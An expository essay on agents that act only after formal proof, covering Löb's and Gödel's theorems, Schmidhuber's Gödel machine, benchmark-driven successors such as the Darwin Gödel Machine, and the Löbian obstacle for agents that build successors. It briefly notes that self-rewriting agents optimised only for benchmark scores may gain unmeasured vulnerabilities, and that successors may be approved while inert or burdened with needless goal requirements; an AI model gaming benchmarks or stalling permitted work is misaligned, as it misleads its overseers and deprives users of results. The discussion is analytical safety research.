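# Inaction in agents that act only on provable guarantees

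## What it means to act only on proof

A proof-based agent is a program that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action will have acceptable consequences. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference, so a simple program can check it. Proofs are attractive for AI safety because they cover every case their assumptions allow, not just the cases somebody tested. The best-known early design is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Later proposals apply the same requirement to agents that build other agents, to the controllers of robots and cars, and to advanced AI in general.

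Such an agent needs a default action for when it has no proof. Designers usually choose something passive, such as keeping the old code, stopping the car, or leaving the world as it is. If it never gets a proof, a machine built to be safe keeps to this default and does nothing.

### The rule and a worked example

Write T for the theory in which the agent reasons, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ". Let G be the goal. The action condition, the rule stating what the agent must prove before it may act, is then:

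take action a only if T ⊢ (a → G); otherwise carry out the fallback.

The arrow means "if ... then", so the agent must prove that a leads to G. G is a specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Besides logic and arithmetic, T needs a world model, a formal description of the environment, because those alone don't determine what happens when a motor turns. The fallback is whatever the agent does when it has no acceptable proof. If the fallback is to do nothing, the result is the null outcome, written ∅, in which the agent has missed its goal and little has changed.

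Suppose two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, start at 0, and an agent's goal is to make their contents add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and any other setting costs $1,000. The agent first considers writing 3 and 5. The sum is right but the product is 15, so a theory that proves only truths contains no proof that this works. The proof for 2 and 6 is short. By the world model, a number written to a register stays there, and since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, G follows. The agent writes 2 and 6 and collects $20.

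The payoffs show why someone might want such a strict rule. A gambler who wrote down a pair with probability p of being right would expect to gain 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is more than the certain $0 from doing nothing only when p exceeds 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. When an error loses fifty times what a success earns and doing nothing loses nothing, someone maximizing expected value would also leave the registers alone unless they were nearly sure.

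Suppose instead that leaving the registers at 0 costs $5,000, because they set the coolant flow in a plant that is overheating. A wrong guess costs $1,000, so any setting is better than none. An agent that follows the action condition but has not yet found its proof still leaves the registers at 0 and loses $5,000. The rule prevents unproved actions, but whether this protects anyone depends on the fallback, which the rule exempts from proof. A designer could require a proof for the fallback too, but an agent that failed to find one would then have no permitted option. In practice, someone other than the agent has to establish beforehand that the fallback is tolerable in every situation where the agent may need it.

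### What such an agent can guarantee

"If the agent writes to the registers, it reaches the goal" is much easier to prove than "the agent will write to the registers and reach the goal". The first claim follows from the design, because the code releases a write only after a checker has accepted a proof of a → G. If everything T proves is true, every write therefore succeeds. The builder doesn't need to know how the proof search works or how hard the puzzle is. If the null outcome is also acceptable, this gives a safety guarantee, meaning a proof that nothing unacceptable happens. The guarantee also holds for an agent that never writes, such as one whose output cable has been cut.

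A performance guarantee is a proof that the agent will act and reach its goal. To give one, the builder must also show that T contains a suitable proof and that the search will find it while the action is still useful. This is feasible with the registers, at least when there is no deadline, because a search that lists all proofs in order of length must eventually reach the short one about 2 and 6. In a richer environment, showing in advance that a suitable proof exists can be close to solving the agent's problem for it.

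Since Leslie Lamport's work in 1977, computer scientists have similarly separated the safety properties of ordinary programs (nothing bad happens) from their liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Take a program that goes through the odd numbers in order and prints the first one that equals the sum of its proper divisors. It is safe because it can never print a wrong answer, but if no such number exists it runs for ever. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while proving liveness requires a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of cases left to check. An agent searching an endless list of possible proofs has no such quantity unless its builder can show that a suitable proof is somewhere on the list.

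The safety guarantee depends on T being sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. If T is unsound, the agent can prove that an action achieves the goal when it doesn't. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so an agent using one could prove that any action achieves the goal, as Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). A consistent theory can also be unsound. Suppose the second register stores one more than the number the agent sends it, but T contains an axiom that contradicts this. The agent will validly prove from T that 2 and 6 succeed, write them, and lose $1,000.

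Soundness has a second use, for gates. A gate is a procedure that must finish and either approve or reject a proposed action or update. It is sound if it never approves something bad and complete if it never rejects something good. Each property is trivial to get without the other: reject everything, or approve everything. The proof checker in front of the registers aims at soundness and offers nothing on completeness, and how far a gate can have both becomes a hard question once a system keeps updating itself. (A complete theory is a different thing: one that proves, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation.)

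### Four reasons for finding no proof

An agent may look the same from outside whatever its reason for staying at its fallback. One possible reason is that it has no good action available. Suppose it must set two registers so that their sum is 8 and their product is 13. The two values must be the roots of x² − 8x + 13 = 0, which are 4 ± √3, so no setting works if the registers hold whole numbers. Inaction is then correct, even for an agent with perfect knowledge.

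An action may also be good even though the axioms don't settle whether it is, usually because the world model is incomplete. If T contains nothing about whether a register keeps its value when the power flickers, no proof search can supply that fact. Hibbard calls logical certainty about the world an illusion, because an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities for what it will observe and on the assumption that its own memory is reliable. He seems right about where the gaps are, but they are less damaging to proof than he suggests, since a proof at least lists the assumptions that somebody needs to check.

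Pure arithmetic has holes as well, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a computer can recognise and which includes a modest amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. By the first incompleteness theorem there is a sentence γ such that

T ⊬ γ and T ⊬ ¬γ,

where ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". Adding γ as an axiom produces a new theory with a new sentence of the same kind. Gödel's own sentences are long and artificial, but there are natural examples, several of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. One is Goodstein's theorem, by which every sequence in a certain family of number sequences eventually comes down to 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, does not prove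 it. Imagine an agent that reasons in PA and has an action that works just in case every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It would wait for ever beside a perfectly good action.

Whether incompleteness affects an agent depends on the form of the statement it must prove. A calculation can confirm that two particular numbers satisfy an equation, so any reasonable theory proves such a statement when it is true. The register agent only has to exhibit two such numbers, so incompleteness does not affect it. Gödel's sentence is a universal claim that no number has a certain property. "Nothing bad happens at any future time" has the same universal form, so an agent that must prove permanent safety may be unable to do so even when the claim is true.

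An agent may also fail to act because it doesn't have time to find a proof. Suppose each register holds a 64-bit number, so that there are 2¹²⁸ possible settings. Checking them all would answer any question about which settings meet the goal, but at a billion settings a second it would take about 10²² years. Hibbard gives the general method for a finite domain with members d₀, ..., dₘ. It replaces "for every x, φ(x)" with "φ(d₀) and ... and φ(dₘ)", replaces "for some x" with the same list joined by "or", and evaluates the result until only true or false remains. Every statement about a finite domain is therefore decidable in principle, though Hibbard notes that the expanded statements may be too long to work with. Shortcuts, a faster machine or a later deadline can overcome this kind of inaction, but they don't help when a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

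Weaver (2013) describes an odder version in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine M reasons in a formal system S and may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. M finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, along with an algorithm that would write that proof out. But the proof of A is astronomically long, so M cannot finish running the algorithm and does not act.

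The remaining cause of inaction is that M needs to reason about its own proofs, but the theory does not let it infer A from "A has a proof."

### Löb's theorem

Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "T proves φ". M's missing step has the form □φ → φ: if T proves φ, then φ is true. Taken for all φ together, these implications express the soundness of T. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, contains a general result about which of the implications T can prove:

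if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

So T proves "if φ has a proof, φ is true" only for those φ that it proves anyway, where the assurance is no use to anyone. The argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. It uses three facts about provability in theories such as PA:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which makes self-reference possible. For any φ the lemma supplies a sentence ψ with T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

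1. T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 3 by D3.
5. T ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. T ⊢ ψ, from line 5 by the choice of ψ.
7. T ⊢ □ψ, from line 6 by D1.
8. T ⊢ φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem drops out at once. Let φ be a contradiction, ⊥, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to ¬□⊥, which is the statement that T is consistent, Con(T). If T proved it, T would by Löb's theorem prove ⊥. Hence, for a consistent T with enough arithmetic,

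T ⊬ Con(T).

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about self-referential sentences, matters to people designing agents because it isolates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. Patrick LaVictoire of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives this explanation in an exposition announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Weaver illustrates the difficulty in a set of cases mostly adapted from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about agents that build other agents. An agent M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S and reports back when it has proved A. Although M knows exactly how the assistant works, it can conclude from the report only that S proves A. To conclude A itself, M must fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though the check is certain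 to succeed. When the assistant is a successor that will act on its own proofs, this difficulty becomes the Löbian obstacle.

An obvious repair is to let M act on □A as well as on A, since the designers trusted S enough to build M around it. Weaver agrees that this solves the problems of the assistant and the astronomically long proof. But M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, and then it still may not act. The condition for acting may also be a general statement, "for every n, A(n)". M may be able to prove that every instance is provable but not be able to prove the general statement. Weaver's example takes A(n) to be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, so S proves A(n). If n is the code of one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be carried out in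 S, so S proves that every instance is provable. But the general statement expresses the consistency of S, which S cannot prove if it is consistent. Weaver shows that every consistent theory of the relevant kind has this gap.

His own remedy adds a new predicate, "assertible", whose rules do not allow A to be inferred from "A is assertible". The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and if S is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic comes out as assertible. M can then be permitted to act on assertible sentences. The trust still comes from the designer rather than the machine, because the designer has decided that assertibility is good enough. Others have given up the demand for proof because, as Stuart Armstrong observed, the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

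### What incompleteness leaves provable

An agent bound by these theorems can still prove useful things. In the register example, 2 + 6 = 8 is a theorem of every theory in question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Gödel's theorem concerns what one particular system can derive, and a sentence that one system leaves open is provable in another, trivially so if the other has it as an axiom. Adding an axiom helps an agent only if somebody has good reason to believe it. Some useful theories are also complete and decidable, including Presburger arithmetic (addition of whole numbers without multiplication), the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations, and elementary Euclidean geometry. An agent that has to show that two straight-sided shapes do not overlap can do all its reasoning in elementary Euclidean geometry.

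The theorem that causes most of the pessimism about programs is Henry Rice's, from 1953. Let P be any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks, such that some programs have it and others lack it. Writing f_x for the function that program x computes, Rice's theorem is that

no algorithm decides, for every x, whether f_x has P.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. To prove this, suppose that a program that runs forever without output counts as safe, and that some program B is unsafe. Take any program M and build a new one that first runs M and then, if M halts, behaves like B. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. An algorithm that decided safety for all programs could therefore be used to decide which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If a program that runs forever without output counts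 as unsafe instead, the same construction works with a safe program in place of B.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably, and treats this as a limit that better engineering will not remove. The argument still allows one fixed system to have a certificate at one moment, and it does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having at most 100 states, which are decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but reach a more practical conclusion. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but the question has a proven answer for an enumerable set of systems built from a finite stock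 of operations that are each proven aligned. They want designers to build from that stock instead of testing an arbitrary model afterwards.

Their reading fits proof-based agents better. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but an agent under the action condition needs a proof about only one action, and it can look among actions whose consequences are easy to reason about. As a result, it passes over good actions whose proofs are hard to find or don't exist. How much value it loses this way depends on the environment, and no general theorem gives the amount.

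Hibbard would go further and avoid the incompleteness theorems altogether. He cites a physical estimate that the universe can take on at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ states over the next trillion years. An agent could therefore reason about its actions in a theory with a finite domain, where every statement is decidable and, he argues, the Löbian obstacle does not arise. He grants that an agent with limited memory and speed may still fail to find the proofs. The finite method works as described for a controller with a few dozen states, but for anything near the size of his estimate, nobody could finish the proofs, and the agent would remain at its fallback just as it does when no proof exists.

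## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

The register agent sits idle until it finds a proof, but a Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program that its designers supply while it searches for one. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the machine needs a proof only to change its own code. The proof must show that the change is worth more than carrying on without it. The machine can change almost any of its code this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

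### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two parts. One, which Schmidhuber calls e(1), handles the environment and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. The other is the proof searcher. Both run on one piece of hardware with a single life, divided into time steps. At each time t the goal is to make the utility u as large as possible, and u is typically the expected sum of all the rewards r still to come:

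u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + ... + r(L) | s, Env ].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and L is the last step of the machine's life. The expectation E uses a probability distribution for how the environment reacts. The designers don't have to know this distribution, as long as they can describe a set that contains it.

The theory T has to cover everything that affects this sum. Its axioms specify how each instruction changes the hardware, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designers assume about the environment, and what u is. The environment axioms may be as weak as "the inputs follow some computable distribution" or strong enough to predict every input. T also includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, and a description of the initial software. That description is not circular, since a program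 can print its own text. From these axioms, the searcher can prove statements about what any program, including itself, would do on this hardware.

The searcher builds proofs by running short programs called proof techniques. A technique can append an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference, or delete a theorem to free memory. It can also read part of the machine's memory and enter the contents as a theorem without deriving them. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so the designers don't have to trust the techniques, much as designers of later suggester and verifier systems don't have to trust the suggester.

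A technique can also store a candidate program, named switchprog, and ask whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem about it. A target theorem has the form

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The present software keeps running unless the bit is set to 1, in which case the machine transfers control to switchprog. The target theorem is therefore that switching at time t₁ is worth more than not switching. The theorem includes a time because checking and switching take time, and a rewrite that helps now may not help later. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock passes t₁, and runs switchprog, which may overwrite everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

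Schmidhuber gives an example in which a target theorem is easy to prove. The problem solver e(1) is very general and needs a long set-up phase before it does anything, but the best possible behaviour in its environment is to press a lever repeatedly. Given a few simple axioms about the lever, there is a short proof that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. In such cases the machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. Doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, for instance, may clearly save more time than the change takes, whatever the exact gain.

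Until the machine proves a target theorem, e(1) runs as its designers wrote it. If e(1) is a learning algorithm, it can still improve with experience, but the way it learns stays the same. A machine that never finds a proof therefore does about as well as e(1) would alone, or slightly worse, because the search takes up computing time. Like the register agent's fallback, e(1) needs no proof to run. If it drives a robot into a wall, the robot will keep hitting the wall until e(1) learns to stop or the searcher proves that another program is better.

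The machine could take a very long time to find a proof that lets it rewrite itself. The searcher gives each proof technique w a prior probability P(w), and in phase i it runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps. If w needs f steps to produce a proof, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, because 1/P(w) does not depend on how hard the proof is. But if the techniques are written in a language of 10 equally weighted instructions, and the one that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, P(w) is 10⁻²⁰. Even if that technique runs for only 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

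### What "globally optimal" covers

Schmidhuber's main result about the design is the global optimality theorem. If T is consistent and can express the utility function, then whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

The proof depends on the fact that a machine that leaves the switchbit at 0 goes on searching and will carry out any better rewrite it later proves useful. The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of those later rewrites. If a better program were coming soon enough to be worth the wait, the inequality would be false, and T could not prove it. This is why Schmidhuber says the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help.

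The last step requires T to be sound, not just consistent. "Globally optimal" here is relative only to what this particular searcher would otherwise have found, given its axioms and remaining life. An excellent program adds nothing to the right-hand side if T cannot prove its value or if the searcher would reach it too late. The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, so, like the register agent's safety guarantee, it holds even for a machine that never makes one.

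Schmidhuber also argues that one proof covers every later level of self-modification, because the utility of a rewrite includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow. For this to work, T must be able to prove that later rewrites are good, even though a future searcher will justify them by proofs in T itself. Löb's theorem obstructs this kind of inference.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of Gödel's limits, even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. One can also construct environments and utility functions in which it never proves any target theorem. A machine with limited time and memory misses even more improvements. Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) lists Rice's theorem among the sources of such cases. On an extreme reading of the theorem, only trivial improvements would ever be provable. Schmidhuber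 had already answered this in the 2003 paper, noting that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its life. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the same problem of time as Hibbard's finite domains.

Schmidhuber adds that the limits needn't worry anyone, since humans can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. This seems wrong, because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after successful trials, and they often do better than if they had waited.

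### The asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in their paper on tiling agents, object to the rule of switching programs whenever the new one is better than the old. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and the present program would save nobody. The rule would accept a program that saves 1,000 people out of 7 billion, even if a little more searching would have produced one that saves everyone. The mistake is permanent if, for example, the small rescue uses up the only rocket.

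Schmidhuber replies that the comparison includes waiting. If the searcher would find the full rescue in time, then leaving the switchbit at 0 is worth nearly 7 billion lives, and a sound theory cannot prove that saving 1,000 is worth more. This answers the objection as stated, because a Gödel machine does not settle for the small rescue when its own search would have found the large one.

But the same feature makes the small rescue hard to approve when it really is the best on offer. The machine has to prove an upper limit on what it would achieve by carrying on, and that depends on what its own search would find. One might hope to prove that the search will never find a proof of some sentence X recommending a better program. With □ for "T proves", as before, this would mean

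T ⊢ ¬□X.

An inconsistent T would prove every statement, including X, so ¬□X (the claim that T does not prove X) implies Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove. The machine's finite life helps somewhat, because "the search finds nothing better in the next N steps" is a finite claim that the machine could settle by simulating the search. But the simulation would generally take about as long as the search itself.

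Schmidhuber's easy examples avoid this problem. No later discovery can beat pressing the lever, because that is already the best possible behaviour. A faster subroutine lets the same search finish sooner. A program that saves all 7 billion people is similar to the lever, since no outcome is better than saving everyone. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse. Once the machine had shown that the program works, the relaxed theorem would be easy to prove. Under the strict version, the machine would also have to prove that waiting would be worse.

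For the 1,000-person rescue, a comparable argument may become available only near the last possible launch date. By then the environment axioms might show that no other rescue can still succeed, so refusing this one means saving nobody. A machine with good enough axioms could prove that and launch. If it doesn't find the proof in time, e(1) keeps running and everyone dies. Unlike the simple rule, which can accept a poor program too early, the Gödel machine can keep waiting for a better program until none can succeed.

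### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses how to build the machine. Two years later, Steunebrink described an actual implementation as ongoing work, in collaboration with MIRI. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he explained that programmers once used self-modifying code to save expensive memory, then largely abandoned it because it led to errors. He thought better automated reasoning could bring it back, with the machine itself determining when and how to modify its code.

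According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel machine could not feasibly be implemented until powerful agents based on large language models became available. Systems since built on these agents rewrite their own code, as Schmidhuber wanted, but without the proofs he required.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The best known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement because, they argue, most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial on balance. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, depending on the language model's training and the task. A stronger theorem prover would not be enough, because it would still need true axioms about how a language model responds to a new tool.

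The DGM works on coding agents, which are Python programs that let a language model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed while the program around it changes. The DGM starts with one simple agent and builds up an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to produce a new agent. The new agent then attempts benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

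After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve changing existing software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Typical changes were an editing tool that replaces a piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model pick the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the run had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

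Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, and both did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications and never improved at writing them, so progress soon tapered off. In the other, the DGM kept only the latest working agent, so a single bad rewrite held back all later agents.

The full DGM benefited from keeping rewrites that lowered scores at first. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule requiring an immediate gain would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could in principle accept such a rewrite, because its utility counts later consequences, but it would first have to prove that the later gains would come.

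The DGM can recover from failed experiments because it keeps the earlier agents and tests new ones in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage. A Gödel machine has only one run, and a bad rewrite may destroy the program that could have undone it. Zhang and colleagues rely on the sandbox, time limits and human monitoring for safety, and they report no harmful behaviour. They also warn that optimising only for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Small gains may also be due to luck, since the score of an agent that solves half of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Statistical Gödel Machines address this by requiring statistical evidence for each update.

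*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the DGM as the first practical Gödel machine built on a foundation model. The description fits its self-rewriting, but the DGM lacks the original Gödel machine's guarantee that every rewrite is an improvement.

Schmidhuber co-authored a successor that tries to get closer to the original. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own benchmark score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the DGM's measure had a correlation of only 0.285 with the best score among an agent's descendants. Their system instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, which raised the correlation to 0.778. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of these tasks, it reached 56.7% in less than half the processor time the DGM took to reach 53.3%.

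Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good, on average, the best agent from each line of descent would be. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's performance counts, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate the quantity it would need to know.

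Other successors extend what the system can change or what it learns from. The DGM's designers hand-wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable too, and their system also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for robots. They say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, have an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own attempt with another agent's, before it edits itself. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model.

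Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely if the evidence is sound. The proof applies to a simplified model in which an agent is a string of correct and incorrect bits. The machine itself does not prove anything about a rewrite before making it.

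## An agent that must trust the successor it builds

When a Gödel machine replaces its own proof searcher, it relies on proofs that the new searcher has not yet found. Likewise, an agent (the parent) that builds a more capable successor to finish its task has to show that the successor's actions will be good before anyone knows what those actions are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the natural argument for trusting the successor fails if both agents reason in the same theory.

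### Where the argument breaks

Suppose the parent faces the two registers again but searches too slowly to find the right numbers. It could build a successor with a faster search and let it write to the registers. The successor follows the same action condition, so it takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent first needs a proof that this will lead to G. It might reason as follows:

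1. The successor's code releases an action only after a checker has accepted a proof. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
2. Whatever T proves is true. So □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. Therefore, if the successor takes b, G follows.

The parent can prove line 1 by inspecting the code, but it cannot prove line 2, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only for actions b for which it already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to prove b → G for every action b the successor might take, and then it would have no use for a successor.

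Suppose the successor writes x and y once it has proved that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. Before approving it, the parent must rule out that the successor will find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. T also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so such a proof would make T inconsistent. To rule it out, the parent would have to prove Con(T) in T, which is impossible if T is consistent. The parent therefore cannot prove that an equally competent successor will multiply 3 by 5 correctly, even though it can do the multiplication itself.

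In this example the parent can easily avoid the problem by building a successor that multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with 12 before writing anything. T can prove that the successor's multiplication routine gives correct products, so the parent no longer has to trust proofs in general. The same method works whenever a finite calculation can check the goal. It fails when the successor has to rely on open-ended reasoning, for example about whether a further rewrite of its own code will turn out well.

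Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't allow the parent to avoid the obstacle by predicting each of the successor's actions. They call this restriction the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A parent that could predict its successor's every action would already be as capable as the successor. So the parent has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses, much as someone can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

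The Löbian obstacle also affects small changes that an agent makes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact. They study agents that, like Gödel machines, approve a change only after proving it safe. They encounter the obstacle while proving that such an agent can justify minor modifications under certain assumptions about the external world.

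### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from trusting a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be T. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each formula φ, the axiom "for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. If T₀ is sound, so are the others. A parent that reasons in T₇ can prove line 2 of the argument for a successor that reasons in T₆, because line 2 follows from one of T₇'s axioms.

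The successor in T₆ can approve one in T₅, and so on down to T₀. An agent that starts in T₇ can therefore justify only seven rewrites. The last agent may still be able to act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀. Starting with an infinite index doesn't remove the limit. An agent whose theory contains every Tₙ can trust a successor in any one of them, but it has to pick a particular n, and that successor can justify only n more rewrites.

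Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. Suppose T₀ is PA. PA proves that, for each starting number, PA has a proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. The extra axioms of T₁ allow it to conclude that every such sequence does reach 0, which is Goodstein's theorem. An agent that reasons in T₁ can therefore take an action that depends on the theorem, but its successor in T₀ would wait forever because PA can't prove the theorem. The successor can't accept the result from its parent's records either, since it has no grounds for trusting a theory stronger than its own.

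A designer could start with a very large index. If an agent started at 10³⁰ and rewrote itself a billion times a second, its index would take about thirty trillion years to reach zero, and even its last successor would reason in T₀. This seems good enough in practice for a single line of successors. A large index doesn't help two agents that need to trust each other, because each would need a stronger theory than the other.

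### Why the parent proves only "G or ∅"

Suppose the successor has a weaker theory, so that the parent can prove that every action it takes leads to G. The parent still can't prove that building the successor leads to G, because the successor may never find a proof and so may never act. There are two cases. If the successor acts, G follows. If it never acts, and its mere presence changes nothing important, the result is the null outcome. The parent can therefore prove only

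build the successor → (G ∨ ∅),

where ∨ means "or". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accordingly relax the action condition, so that an agent may take an action if it proves that the result is G or ∅. The successor gets the same relaxed condition, and so can build successors of its own.

A successor that never acts meets this condition, and so does one with needless requirements added to its goal. Suppose the successor may write to the registers only if it proves that the numbers add up to 8, multiply to 12, and include an odd number. Anything that meets all three requirements also meets the original two, so the parent can complete its proof. But the only solutions are 2 and 6 in either order, and both numbers are even, so the parent has approved a successor that will never write anything. Later generations could add further requirements and still be approved.

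The condition also doesn't account for what the parent gives up. If the parent had kept searching, it might have found 2 and 6 itself and collected $20. By handing over to an inert successor, it gets $0, and in the overheating plant it loses $5,000. One could test the candidates that pass the proof on easier puzzles and build whichever does best. The proof would then guard against harmful actions, and the tests would give some evidence, though no guarantee, that the successor will act.

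### Requiring a proof that the successor will act

Weaver asks for more. In his version the parent must also prove that, if it activates the successor, the successor will take some action. Writing Act(b) for "the successor takes action b", the extra requirement is

T ⊢ activate → there is a b such that Act(b).

This excludes inert successors and removes ∅ from the conclusion. If the successor must act and all its actions lead to G, then activating it leads to G. The parent must still prove that its successor will act, and Weaver briefly suggests two ways it might do so.

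In one case, the parent already knows a brute-force method of achieving G and wants the successor to look for a faster one. The successor can always fall back on the known method, so it will certainly act. With the 64-bit registers, such a method exists as long as the puzzle has a solution, but it could take 10²² years. If the goal has a deadline, the guarantee helps only if brute force can meet it. And if brute force is quick enough, the parent could have used it without building a successor. The successor saves time, but it doesn't add to the goals the parent can prove it will reach.

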